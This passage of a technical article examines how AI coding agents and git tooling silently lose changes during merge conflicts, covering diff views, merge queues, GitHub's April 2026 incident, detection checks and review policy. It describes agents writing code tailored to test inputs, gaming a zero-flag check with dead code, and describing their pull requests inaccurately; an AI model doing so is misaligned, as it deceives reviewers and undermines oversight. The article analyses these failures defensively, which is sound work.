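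Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, cause false alarms. SAM runs each test three times on each version and discards it if the results vary, yet two of its three false alarms still came from flaky tests. Suppose a test passes half the time at random on every version. The chance that it fails three times on the base, passes three times on one side and fails three times on the merge is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. A large set of generated tests could include enough flaky ones to produce this pattern by chance. Repeating a test immediately also doesn't help if the cause, such as an overloaded server, lasts for several minutes.

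A stable test can also reject correct code. Schesch and Ernst describe problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses projects' own tests to grade models' solutions to real programming tasks. Some tests required exact details that the task description didn't mention, and unreliable environments made others fail. Correcting this took 93 professional developers and reduced the benchmark from 2,294 tasks to 500. If a team automatically rejects every merge that fails an old test, it could reject good merges for the same reasons.

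A model can also write code that passes the tests without preserving the behaviour they were meant to protect. Running tests from the original commits prevents it from deleting or weakening them, but if it can read the tests, it can write code for their specific inputs:

```python
def retry_delay(n):
    if n == 10:
        return 60
    return 2**n + random()
```

This version passes the main side's test and keeps the jitter for every other input. It also passes the test in the last column of the `retry_delay` table, so both sides' changes appear to have survived. But after eleven failures, the program waits more than 34 minutes.

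A reviewer would probably notice this deliberately crude example, but the same problem could be harder to recognise in a larger function. Teams can make this kind of code less likely to pass by testing a range of inputs, such as every failure count from 1 to 20. They can also generate new tests after the model has finished, so that it can't tailor its resolution to them. They should generate these tests from the two versions being merged, because a test generated from the merged code alone could treat the 34-minute wait as correct.

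## What a reviewer can and cannot see in a merge

A reviewer may notice a lost change that no test covers, but only if the change appears in the comparison they read. Git and GitHub can compare a merge with several earlier versions of the code. Their default views hide some losses completely, and which ones they hide depends partly on which side of the merge lost its change.

### The pull request page

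A pull request on GitHub shows the difference between the merge base and the latest version of the branch, according to GitHub's *Branches*. Before anyone merges main into the `jitter` branch, the return line of `retry_delay` therefore appears like this:

```diff
-    return 2**n
+    return 2**n + random()
```

Merging main into the branch makes main's latest commit the new merge base, so the page now compares the branch with main. If the resolution kept only the branch's line, the reviewer sees this:

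```diff
-    return min(2**n, 60)
+    return 2**n + random()
```

The lost cap is visible, but only as part of a line that the feature was expected to change. The added line is also identical to the one that reviewers may have approved before the merge. A good resolution removes the same old line:

```diff
-    return min(2**n, 60)
+    return min(2**n, 60) + random()
```

The reviewer has to notice that the new line no longer contains `min`. Other losses from main are easier to spot. For example, if the resolution also deleted the test from main, the page shows a deleted test with no obvious connection to jitter.

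If the resolution kept main's line instead, the merged code has lost the jitter. The return line matches main, so it doesn't appear in the pull request. The only trace is the added line `from random import random`, an unused import that a linter might flag. If the model removed the import too, the file disappears from the pull request, and a reviewer would have to remember that the branch used to change it to notice the loss.

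A reviewer can also miss a loss because the page doesn't display the file. GitHub may omit a file's diff when the pull request exceeds GitHub's size limits or when a rule in the project's `.gitattributes` file hides the diff.

### Merge commits in Git

For a merge commit, `git show` prints a dense combined diff by default, which compares the result with both parents at once. According to Git's manual, this format omits a hunk if the parents contain only two versions of it and the merge takes one of them unchanged. Git's maintainer, Hamano (2019), confirmed in the mailing-list thread *'git show -c' omits hunk even though file was modified* that Git does this on purpose, and that it doesn't list a file with no hunks left to show.

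The format highlights code written during the merge, but a silent reversal often contains no new code. If the resolution kept the branch's line and main changed nothing else in `network.py`, the merged file is identical to the branch's version. `git show` then prints the commit message but nothing about that file. It also omits the deletion of the main side's test, because the branch never had that test.

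A resolution that combines the two sides does appear. For the merge that adds jitter after the cap, the output includes these lines:

```
  def retry_delay(n):
-     return 2**n + random()
 -    return min(2**n, 60)
++    return min(2**n, 60) + random()
```

The first column compares the result with the branch, and the second compares it with main. A minus sign marks a line that the parent had but the result lacks, and two plus signs mark a line that neither parent had. A reviewer who relies on `git show` would therefore see the careful resolution but not the one that dropped the cap.

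`git log -p` lists commits with their changes, but it normally shows no changes for merge commits. Searches with `git log -S` also skip merges unless the developer asks for merge diffs. A developer who runs `git log -S'min(2**n, 60)'` to find out when the cap disappeared will therefore find the commit that added it but not the merge that removed it.

Squashing the pull request avoids part of this problem. The removal of the cap becomes an edit in an ordinary commit, so `git log -p` shows it just as the pull request page did, but the loss of the jitter still leaves no trace on main.

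### A file's history

Someone who remembers adding the cap may check the file's history with `git log network.py`. By default, Git shows the simplest history that explains the file's current content, so when it reaches a merge whose version of the file matches one parent, it follows only that parent. If the merge kept the branch's whole file, the log lists the commit that added jitter and the commits before it, but omits both the commit that added the cap and the merge that dropped it.

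According to Git's manual, users often know that a commit changed a file but can't find that commit in the file's history. In the manual's example, a merge left out two developers' edits and used a third version.

Git omits the commit that added the cap only because the whole file matches one parent. If main had also changed another function in `network.py` and that change survived the merge, the merged file would match neither parent. Git would then follow both parents and list the commit, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the cap was still there.

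### Comparisons that reveal a loss

Git has several commands that do expose these losses, though a reviewer has to know to ask for them:

| Command | What Git compares | If the cap is lost | If the jitter is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git show --diff-merges=separate` | The merge with each parent in turn | The comparison with main shows the cap removed | The comparison with the branch shows the jitter removed |
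| `git show --remerge-diff` | The merge with Git's own automatic attempt | Main's line disappears from between the markers | The branch's line disappears from between the markers |
| `git range-diff` | Each commit before and after a rebase | The rebased commit now removes the cap | The rebased commit no longer adds jitter |
| `git log --full-history -- network.py` | The file in each commit with the same file in all its parents | The commit that added the cap is listed | The commit that added jitter is listed |

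The most direct method is to compare the merge with each parent. An independent review found the text that Antigravity had replaced with blank lines this way. But the output can be very long, because the comparison with the branch includes everything that main gained since the two diverged, which could be hundreds of commits.

`--remerge-diff` usually produces much less to read. Git repeats the merge of the two parents, keeps any conflict markers in a temporary copy, and compares that copy with the recorded merge. For the lost cap, the output looks like this, with shortened labels:

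```diff
 def retry_delay(n):
-<<<<<<< jitter
     return 2**n + random()
-=======
-    return min(2**n, 60)
->>>>>>> main
```

The reviewer can see both conflicting versions and which one was kept. Changes that Git merged cleanly don't appear unless someone altered them afterward, so a deleted test or an unrelated edit outside the conflict hunk stands out. According to *show, log*, the commit that added this option to Git, exposing such edits is part of the option's purpose, because people sometimes need to edit code outside the conflict to fix a semantic problem but might also use a merge to hide unrelated changes.

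An empty `--remerge-diff` result means only that the merge matches Git's automatic attempt. For example, the endless retry loop comes from two edits that merge cleanly, so the command shows nothing. The command also needs a merge commit with two parents. If the project squashes its pull requests, a reviewer has to run it on the branch before the squash.

After a rebase, there is no merge commit to inspect, so a developer can use `range-diff` instead. Git's manual recommends it for checking a rebase that required conflict resolution. It pairs each old commit with its rebased version and compares their patches. If the rebase kept the branch's line, the relevant part looks like this:

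```
  def retry_delay(n):
--    return 2**n
+-    return min(2**n, 60)
 +    return 2**n + random()
```

The first column shows how the patch changed, and the second shows what the patch does to the code. The original commit removes `return 2**n`, while the rebased commit removes the cap. The author wrote the jitter before the cap reached the branch, so they can't have meant to remove the cap.

`range-diff` needs the branch's old commits, so whoever rebases should keep a reference to them. It pairs commits by similarity, so a small commit that changed a lot during the rebase may appear as one deleted commit and one new one. Raising `--creation-factor` can help.

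To find a loss that has already reached main, a reviewer can use `--full-history`, which makes Git follow every parent and list the commits that the default view left out. In a busy project, it also lists many irrelevant merges. Adding `--simplify-merges` removes most of these merges but keeps the one that discarded the cap. Git has to walk the entire history first, which can be slow in a large repository. The `--show-pulls` option adds the merge that brought the pull request into main, and that merge's message may explain why one version replaced the other.

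### Checking which lines survived

Reviewers are unlikely to run these commands on every merge, but a CI job could automate much of the checking. It would compare each side with the base and flag any added lines that are missing from the merged code. Whoever resolved the conflict would then have to explain each missing line, for example by saying where its effect is now or who decided to drop it.

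Git keeps added lines when it merges a region cleanly, so flags should come almost entirely from conflict resolutions and other edits someone made during the merge. The script should calculate the differences itself instead of reading the output of `range-diff`, which, according to Git's manual, is meant for people and may change.

For `retry_delay`, comparing whole lines gives these results:

| Merged code | Main's line missing? | Branch's line missing? |
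|---|---|---|
| `return 2**n + random()` | Yes | No |
| `return min(2**n, 60)` | No | Yes |
| `return min(2**n + random(), 60)` | Yes | Yes |
| `return min(2**n, 60) + random()` | Yes | Yes |
| Both original return lines, main's first | No | No |

The check flags both silent reversals. It also raises twice as many flags for each defensible resolution as for each reversal, because combining the two edits replaces both original lines. Only the last version, in which the jitter never runs, has no flags.

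The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of a merge's quality. If a team required zero flags, an agent could comply by keeping both lines, or by copying a missing line into code that never runs. The written reasons are more useful. An agent with a defensible resolution could explain that the new line still limits the delay and adds jitter, while an agent that produced the first version in the table would have to explain why the 60-second cap is gone.

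Refactoring causes more false alarms. Suppose main renames the function `retry_delay` to `backoff_delay`, and the branch adds 40 calls under the old name. A correct merge changes all 40 calls, so the check flags 40 missing lines. The rename explains all 40, and a script can verify this by applying the new name to the old lines and checking that the results are in the merged code.

When one side of a merge moves a function, a check for lost lines can raise false alarms or miss real losses. If main moves `retry_delay` to `backoff.py` while the branch adds jitter to it in `network.py`, a correct merge puts the jitter in `backoff.py`. A check that looks for each line in its original file flags the jitter line as missing. A check that searches the whole project doesn't, but it accepts a merge that leaves the jitter in an unused copy of the function in `network.py`. Running both sides' tests can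 catch this error if one of those tests checks the jitter.

A list of added lines also can't show that a merge has undone a deletion. In the Jedis build conflict, o4-mini restored a field that one side had removed, and the merge could still have contained every line the two sides had added. The check should also flag any line that one side deleted and the merge brought back.

Developers' own merges suggest that such a check would flag many results. *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2026) applied an automatic checker to 2,582 Java merges in which Git had reported conflicts and developers had committed a resolution. By the paper's correctness criteria, 711 of the resolutions (27.5 percent) were incorrect. In some of these, developers had added new code after merging correctly. In nearly all the others, they had picked changes from one or both sides.

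That checker used different criteria, so 27.5 percent isn't an estimate of how many merges the surviving-lines check would flag. But it too would flag merges where a developer deliberately picked one side.

### The agent's own explanation

GitLab (2026) announced a beta feature in which an agent resolves a merge request's conflicts, pushes the result and leaves a comment summarising the conflict and how it was resolved. The comment is there so that the next reviewer doesn't have to work out the agent's decision from the code. The announcement gives no figures on how accurate these comments are.

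An agent's explanation can contain information that no diff shows. Suppose an agent writes that it added jitter after the cap to keep clients spread out during a long outage. The reviewer then knows that the agent considered both changes, and can ask the cap's author whether waits of up to 61 seconds are acceptable.

However, the agent can't explain a loss it didn't detect. If it wrongly treated the two return lines as an old and a new version of the same formula, it might write that it kept the newer version, which adds jitter. That would accurately describe its choice without mentioning the cap.

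Agents also sometimes describe their work incorrectly. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 1.7 percent had descriptions that poorly matched the code. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot.

The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4 percent of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0 percent it left out significant changes. Similarly, a comment on a merge could say that the agent kept the cap when it didn't, or not mention that the agent dropped it.

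The 1.7 percent figure probably misses many errors of this size. Gong and colleagues calculated it with a score based on whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. A false sentence about one line could pass all three checks. In a hand-labelled sample, the score detected only 55 percent of even the clear mismatches it was designed to find.

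*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that agents' descriptions generally match their code changes closely. But it measured the similarity between each description and the whole set of changes, so a description could score well and still be wrong about the cap. Neither study looked specifically at merges.

The safest arrangement is for a script to list the missing lines and for the agent to supply only the reasons. Lines the agent overlooked will then still appear on the list, and the reviewer can check each reason against the code.

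### How well reviewers find faults in merges

Searches of research preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how often people catch faults in merges. Gong and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. They found that projects accepted 28.3 percent of pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions, compared with 80.0 percent of the rest. But 234 of the 406 mismatched requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4 percent of those. Some may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The lower acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers would notice one false statement in an otherwise finished merge.

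There is slightly more evidence about models. The judge in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* accepted none of the older tools' bad resolutions, but it was shown the developers' own resolution, which reviewers don't normally have. The study also tested a judge given only the base, the two sides and the proposed resolution. On 20 false conflicts, where the edits overlapped but were compatible, this judge accepted 15 of the 16 good resolutions and two of the four bad ones.

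Four bad resolutions are too few to estimate reliably how often this judge would accept one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 93 percent. In the study, the judge's results on true conflicts don't count as a measure of correctness, because those conflicts have no single right answer without more context.

One of the study's examples, from the Java project Dubbo, shows how a one-sided resolution can mislead a reviewer. The judge, which hadn't been given the developers' answer, found it reasonable to take one side whole, but this didn't match what the developers had intended. A model might do better if it had a list of missing lines and checked the reason for each, instead of judging the merge as a whole, but the study didn't test this.

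## Merge queues, monitoring and recovery

After reviewers approve a pull request, main can change before the merge. A merge queue therefore tests approved pull requests in order, each combined with the ones ahead of it. The idea is older than coding agents. *Making never break the build scale*, a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street, describes the programmer Graydon Hoare's rule that a team should automatically maintain a repository that always passes its tests. A bot can enforce the rule by combining each pull request with the latest main and testing the result.

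### Two pull requests in a queue

Suppose one pull request caps `retry_delay` at 60 seconds. Another adds the loop that gives up once the delay exceeds 3,600 seconds, with a test that simulates 20 failures and checks that the program has given up. Each passes CI alone, since the loop does end as long as there is no cap. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, this would happen:

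1. The cap's author adds that pull request to the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch containing the current main and the cap, and CI tests it.
2. The loop's author adds the second pull request. GitHub creates another temporary branch containing main, the cap and the loop, and CI tests that too.
3. The first temporary branch passes. On the second, the delay never exceeds 60 seconds, so the program doesn't give up and the test fails.
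4. GitHub merges the cap, removes the loop's pull request from the queue and shows the reason on its page.

If both had passed, GitHub would have merged the second temporary branch, which already contains both changes. If the cap had failed, GitHub would have rebuilt the second branch without it and tested the loop again.

The failed test doesn't show which change is wrong. If the loop had been queued first, GitHub would have merged it and removed the cap from the queue.

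The cap and the jitter conflict textually, so GitHub can't combine them and removes whichever pull request comes second from the queue. That pull request's author, or a coding agent, then has to merge main into the branch and resolve the conflict there. The queue tests the resolved branch, but if an agent drops both the cap and its test, the queue merges the branch and main ends up without the cap.

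A queue is therefore supposed to guarantee that main receives the combination CI tested, but it can't guarantee that the tests would detect a lost change. Projects can also weaken the first guarantee. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, administrators can merge directly without waiting for the requirements if branch protection settings allow it. Another setting lets a pull request that failed its checks merge in a group if the group's last pull request passed. GitHub offers this for projects with flaky tests, but the failure may be real. If one pull request loses the cap and the next deletes the cap's test, the group passes.

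### The GitHub failure of April 23, 2026

On April 23, 2026, GitHub's own merge queue removed approved code from its customers' main branches. The fault affected pull requests that the queue squashed, in groups of more than one. Later merges in these groups undid the changes from earlier ones. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the notice on its status page, gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
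|---|---|
| 16:05 | Start of the period in which the queue merged pull requests incorrectly |
| 19:50 | GitHub announces that it is investigating |
| 19:58 | GitHub has found the cause and is reverting the change responsible |
| 20:43 | End of the affected period |
| 21:18 | GitHub announces the fix, but is still rolling it out to a separate version of its service, Enterprise Cloud with Data Residency |
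| 21:43 | GitHub closes the incident |

The notices that day said the fault affected both squashing and rebasing. GitHub later corrected this to squashing alone.

The cause was new code for computing the merge base (the last common version). The Stack, a technology news site, quotes GitHub's explanation that the code belonged to an unreleased feature. Engineers had meant to keep it switched off with a feature flag, but the flag didn't cover every case. According to Oleg's blog post *GitHub Merge Queue Incident*, which quotes the company's analysis, GitHub's tests had mostly used groups with a single pull request, which didn't trigger the fault.

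The rules of three-way merging show how a wrong base can remove a change without causing a conflict. Suppose the first pull request in a group adds the cap, and the second edits an unrelated file and never touches `retry_delay`. The outcome for the return line depends on which version the queue uses as the base:

| Base used | Text in the base | Text on main | Text on the branch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
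| The last common version | `2**n` | `min(2**n, 60)` | `2**n` | The cap stays |
| A later version that already has the cap | `min(2**n, 60)` | `min(2**n, 60)` | `2**n` | The cap disappears |

With the correct base, only main has changed the line, so the merge keeps main's text. With the later base, the branch appears to have deleted the cap, although the branch's author may never have seen it. The branch also appears to have undone every other change that main has and the branch lacks.

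GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, gave a count of 2,804 pull requests, or about 0.07 percent of the more than 4 million merged that day. Its chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, later put the final count at 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. He said GitHub's first figures were slightly higher because the company had counted cautiously. The Stack mistakenly gives 2,092 as the number of projects.

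In the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes an engineer at Modal, one of the affected companies, who objected that presenting the damage as a share of 4 million merges made it look small. The objection is fair, because most of those merges were never at risk. The fault required a queue, squashing and a group of at least two, so the share affected among merges that met all three conditions must have been higher.

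GitHub learned of the problem from customers, which Oleg says happened about three and a half hours after it deployed the faulty code. Its monitoring checked whether the service was available, and the queue kept accepting and merging pull requests throughout the failure. GitHub's availability report for April (GitHub, 2026) lists ten incidents. The merge queue failure isn't among them, although an unrelated network fault that began within minutes of the first bad merges is. The report refers readers to Fedorov's post for the major incidents.

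None of these accounts attributes the failure to a language model. The failure still matters for merges that models resolve, because it shows that an approved change can disappear after review, when nobody is looking at the pull request any more.

### Comparing what landed with what passed

Two companies that sell competing merge queues disagree about what GitHub's CI had tested. Danjou (2026), writing for Mergify in *A merge queue is critical infrastructure. Build it accordingly*, says that the tests ran on one commit and the queue then built a different one for main. Trunk's *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* claims that GitHub started the temporary branches from the point where each feature branch had split from main, tested them in that state, and then put their contents on main.

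In Trunk's account, CI could not have caught the fault, because a temporary branch without the cap would also lack the cap's test, and the old code would pass the old tests. GitHub mentions a wrong merge base in its published explanation, but that doesn't settle which account is right. Both vendors have a commercial interest in presenting the fault as a flaw in GitHub's design.

The disagreement affects which check would have caught the fault. If Danjou is right, a script could have found it by comparing the files that CI tested with the files that landed. Git makes this cheap, because it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the complete contents of each version:

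```
git rev-parse HEAD^{tree}
```

This command prints the tree hash, a fingerprint of the files alone, so two commits with identical files have the same hash even if their messages, dates or parents differ. CI has to store the hash when the tests pass. Danjou warns that the comparison is difficult afterward because the tested commit is no longer on the branch, and that most teams don't keep enough records to reconstruct it.

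If Trunk is right, the two hashes would have matched, since the queue tested the wrong files and then merged those same files. Comparing the change that landed with the change that reviewers had approved would have revealed the error. In Trunk's example, an approved pull request added 29 lines and removed 34, but the resulting commit on main added 245 and removed 1,137, a difference that even a script that only counted lines would have detected.

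The vendors' designs show why a team might want both comparisons. Mergify says it lands the exact commit that CI tested, so any mistake in building that commit also reaches main. Trunk never puts its test branches on main and instead has GitHub merge each pull request normally, so the merged files could differ from the tested ones.

Neither comparison helps if the approved pull request already contains the loss, for example because an agent dropped the cap while resolving a conflict and the reviewer overlooked it. A third check would look for recently added lines that a merge removes. After each merge, a script would list the lines that disappeared from main and run `git blame` on the previous version to find who added each one and when. If another pull request added a line within, say, the last two weeks, the script would notify the line's author, who is most likely to know whether it should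 still be there.

Developers often revise new code on purpose, so this check would raise many false alarms in an active project. If the approved change included the removal, a message to the author is enough. Otherwise, the queue should stop, because each further merge makes the repair harder.

Mergify's product documentation describes a narrower check, which flags a pull request that merged without changing main. That can happen if a conflict resolution keeps main's side everywhere.

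The table shows which faults each check can detect, assuming that reviewers approved the pull request after an agent resolved its conflicts:

| Check | Queue lands files that CI didn't test | Queue builds the tested files wrongly | Approved resolution drops the cap | Approved resolution drops the jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landed files against tested files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Landed change against approved change | Yes | Yes | No | No |
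| Removal of recently added lines | Yes, if the lost lines are recent | Yes, if the lost lines are recent | Yes | No |
| Pull request that changed nothing | No | No | No | Only if it contained nothing else |

The missing jitter is hard to detect at this stage because it never reached main, so comparing main before and after the merge can't reveal the loss. The surviving-lines check has to find it before the merge.

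### Finding the faulty merge

A team that discovers a missing change should first pause merging, then find the merge that removed it. If someone remembers the text, Git can search main for it:

```
git log --first-parent -m -S'min(2**n, 60)'
```

The first option follows main's own sequence of versions, and `-m` includes the changes that each merge made to main. The search lists every commit that changed how many times the text appears, so it finds both the merge that added the cap and the one that removed it.

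The text may be a poor guide, for instance if someone rewrote the cap before it disappeared, and a test then works better. `git bisect` starts from a version that passes the test and a later one that fails, then repeatedly tries a version halfway between them. It needs about ten runs to search 1,000 commits. The developer should keep a copy of the test outside the repository, because the faulty merge may have deleted it.

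### Putting the change back

If the merge lost only one or two changes, the simplest repair is to apply them again in new commits. `git cherry-pick` copies the change from an earlier commit. When a developer uses it to restore the cap to a version of main that has the jitter, Git reports the original conflict again because both changes affect the same line, and someone can then decide how to combine them. But if the developer has turned on rerere, Git's feature for reusing recorded resolutions, it may reapply the same wrong resolution.

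If a merge lost a lot of code, undoing the whole merge may be quicker. `git revert -m 1` creates a new commit that reverses the merge's effect on main. In the `retry_delay` example, this restores the cap and removes the jitter.

Reverting the merge causes a problem later, when the team wants the jitter too. The reverted merge is still in main's history, so merging the same branch again brings in only commits made since that merge. The usual remedy is to revert the revert. In WebKit Bugzilla (2022), the bug tracker of a browser engine, a developer describes relanding a change in two commits, one that reverses the revert and another that adds the fix. The project's rules required the developer to squash them, which made the fix harder to review on its own.

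Reverting the revert is risky after a silent reversal, because it repeats everything the faulty merge did to main. It would restore the jitter but also remove the cap again. It is safer to start a new branch from the repaired main and cherry-pick the jitter onto it, which brings up the conflict again. If the team had squashed the original pull request, merging the old branch again would have the same effect.

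Customers had more work to do after the GitHub failure. GitHub stresses that no commits were lost, since Git still stored all of them, but admits that it couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. It sent administrators step-by-step instructions, and The Pulse describes the manual procedure as reverting the squashed commit and reapplying the missing commits one by one. An engineer at Zipline, another affected company, complained two days later that GitHub had not helped the company identify the affected repositories and pull requests.

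According to The Stack, some teams had to force-push, which replaces main's history with a corrected version. This leaves a cleaner record but can cause the same loss again. Suppose a colleague starts a branch after the cap has disappeared, and the team then rewinds main to the last good version and redoes the merges. The last commit shared by the branch and the new main predates the faulty merge and contains the cap. The new main still has the cap but the branch doesn't, so when the branch is merged, Git treats the difference as the colleague's deletion and removes the cap from main without reporting a conflict.

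Adding a repair commit on top of the faulty merge avoids this. The last version that main and the colleague's branch have in common then lacks the cap. Only main has changed the line since, so Git keeps the cap when the colleague's branch merges. If a team has to force-push anyway, it should find every branch that started from the bad version or merged it, and move that work onto the corrected main.

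### Preventing conflicts between agents

Smaller pull requests conflict less often, though splitting up a large one may not reduce the total number of conflicts.

Better evidence supports updating branches often. Subramanian and colleagues traced many conflicts between agents' pull requests to branches that had started from different versions of main. Agents can avoid some of these conflicts by regularly merging main into their branches. A more recent starting point would also have limited the damage on April 23. According to Trunk, a branch 50 commits behind main removed all 50 when it merged. However, each update is a merge in which an agent can drop changes, so every update needs the same checks as any other merge.

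Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, also recommends a register of tasks with short leases to stop two agents from working on the same thing at once. Each entry records who is changing a shared part of the program, when they expect to finish and where the result will appear. Agents declare which files and interfaces they expect to change, and stop to ask if they need something assigned to another task. Hall also suggests letting one agent write while others only investigate or criticise.

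Hall advises assigning ownership by behaviour as well as by file. The retry loop is in a different file from `retry_delay`, so a lock on `network.py` wouldn't have stopped the loop's author from relying on delays of more than an hour. A lease on the program's retry behaviour would have put the two authors in touch before either wrote any code.

Hall offers this advice from experience, without measurements. *CooperBench* provides some indirect support for having a single writer, since single agents did better than pairs. Agents in some of the pairs broke promises to each other. A register that relies on agents to follow it could fail the same way, so software should enforce the leases, for example by rejecting a push that changes files under someone else's lease.

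Giving each agent its own working copy prevents one agent from erasing another's uncommitted files, such as the 25 drafts that Claude Code deleted during a rebase. But if two agents change the same code, separate copies only postpone the conflict until they merge. By then, each agent may have worked for hours without seeing the other's edits, so there may be more to reconcile. Hall adds that agents in separate directories can still share a test database, so one agent's run can affect another's results.

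## Which merges need a person's approval

A team that lets language models resolve conflicts has to decide when a person must approve the result. That depends partly on how much authority the model has:

| Authority | What the model does | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Writes a resolution in a developer's working copy | Accept or change it, then commit |
| Commit | Commits the resolution to the branch and pushes it | Review the pull request and merge it |
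| Merge | Brings the resolved branch into main | Nothing, unless the project's rules require an approval |

### How much authority current products have

VS Code's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025) introduced AI assistance for conflicts in the merge editor. The AI proposes a resolution, and the developer still makes the commit.

Approval can be a formality even at this level. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that some agent sessions list each edit for the developer to keep or undo, and that staging a file in the editor automatically keeps its pending edits. Developers also stage a file to tell Git that its conflicts are resolved, so this routine step accepts all the agent's pending edits to it. The list also omits changes that an agent makes through terminal commands. If an agent ran `git checkout --ours`, as Amirkhani's did, the list wouldn't show what it had discarded.

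GitHub's Copilot cloud agent resolves merge conflicts, checks the build and tests in its own environment, then commits and pushes the result. In March 2026 developers had to request a resolution in a comment, and in April GitHub added a button that fills in the comment (*Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent*). GitHub had already limited such requests to people with write access to the repository (*Copilot coding agent*, 2025).

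By default, the project's own GitHub Actions workflows, which many teams use for CI, don't start automatically after Copilot pushes. A person must first inspect the changes and click a button, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, because workflows can have access to secrets. That person could reasonably check only that the code is safe to run, and not whether the merge kept both sides' changes.

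Agent Merge, a preview feature in *Visual Studio Code 1.136* (2026), uses an agent to address review comments, fix failed checks, resolve conflicts, and rerun workflows until the pull request is ready to merge. Neither the release notes nor GitHub's announcement describes it as performing the merge.

GitHub's *Managing pull requests with the /pr command* describes a command in Copilot's terminal program, `/pr automerge` (also available as `/pr agentmerge`), that runs a similar loop but then turns on GitHub's auto-merge. GitHub merges the pull request once it has met every remaining requirement, including any required approvals and the merge queue. If a project requires no approvals, the model's resolution can reach main without anyone having read it.

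The loop also handles review comments. If a reviewer asks about the missing cap, Copilot can change the code, reply and mark the discussion as resolved. It leaves a discussion open if it needs the developer's input.

GitLab's Resolve with Duo, in beta since May 2026, commits and pushes its resolution after a user clicks a button. GitLab says the agent reports when it can't resolve a conflict safely. Under a more cautious earlier design plan, GitLab's *Resolve conflict with Duo*, the agent would have shown its plan and waited for the user's approval before editing anything, and it would have recommended manual review of a conflict involving payments and security. The announcement of the beta mentions neither step. The design plan also set a target that fewer than 5 percent of resolutions should need correction, but GitLab hasn't published a result. A resolution that silently undid a change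 would count toward that figure only if someone noticed it.

CodeRabbit has the most detailed rules for when its agent should decline to resolve a conflict. The agent declines if the conflict involves security-critical code, such as authentication or access control, or business logic in which the two sides made incompatible decisions. If it declines one file, it abandons the whole attempt and commits nothing. But the company describes the bar for declining as "intentionally high" and expects the agent to attempt the vast majority of conflicts.

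| Product | Who starts it | What it checks | Can it abstain? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot comment or button | Someone with write access | Build and tests | Not documented | Reviewers the project requires |
| Agent Merge | A developer who enables it for a session | The pull request's checks, repeatedly | Not documented | Reviewers the project requires |
| `/pr automerge` | A developer in the terminal | The pull request's checks, repeatedly | It can stop trying to fix CI and leave questions open | Reviewers the project requires, or nobody |
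| Resolve with Duo | A user on the merge request page | Not specified for this feature | Yes | Reviewers the project requires |
| CodeRabbit | A user, by comment or checkbox | Conflict markers, build and linter | Yes, for the whole merge | Reviewers the project requires |

According to their documentation, none of these products requires a person to approve the resolution before the push. They rely on the ordinary pull request review, which may already have happened.

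### The argument for approving every resolution

A team could require a person to approve every conflict that a model resolves. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. Models make enough mistakes to matter.
2. Automatic checks miss some of those mistakes.
3. Reviewers would catch enough of the remaining mistakes to justify the delay.

There is good evidence that models make mistakes when resolving merge conflicts. The best model in Merge-Bench wrote different code from the developers for about a third of Java hunks. Not all of those answers were wrong, but even a low error rate could matter, because the harm from losing a fix can far outweigh the benefit of a correct resolution.

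The premise about automatic checks is true of most projects, because they have no tests for many of the changes a merge could lose. A team could try to write tests good enough to replace reviewers.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler in early 2026 without active human intervention. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. When it finished a task, it merged the other agents' changes with its own and pushed the result to a shared repository. Carlini reports that conflicts were frequent but that Claude was able to resolve them.

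The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. The experiment shows that agents can build a large working program while resolving their own merge conflicts.

The experiment also shows how much this depends on the tests. Near the end of the project, Claude frequently broke existing functions when it added new ones. Carlini added a CI pipeline and stricter enforcement to stop new commits from breaking working code. Even so, in describing the finished compiler's limitations, he writes that new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". He doesn't say how many of these faults came from merges, so the experiment gives no error rate for conflict resolution.

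When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could find a different bug.

Few projects have a trusted program to compare with. For `retry_delay`, no reference version can show whether 60 seconds is a strict limit. Carlini writes that the tests must be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem, and that he is concerned programmers might deploy software they have never personally verified.

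Some companies have dropped human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Online reactions are mixed, and some developers argue that people should still review selected concerns.

### Whether reviewers would catch the mistakes

The premise about reviewers has the weakest support, because no recent study has measured how often people notice faults in merges. The evidence about how much attention reviewers can give is better.

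*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

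Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
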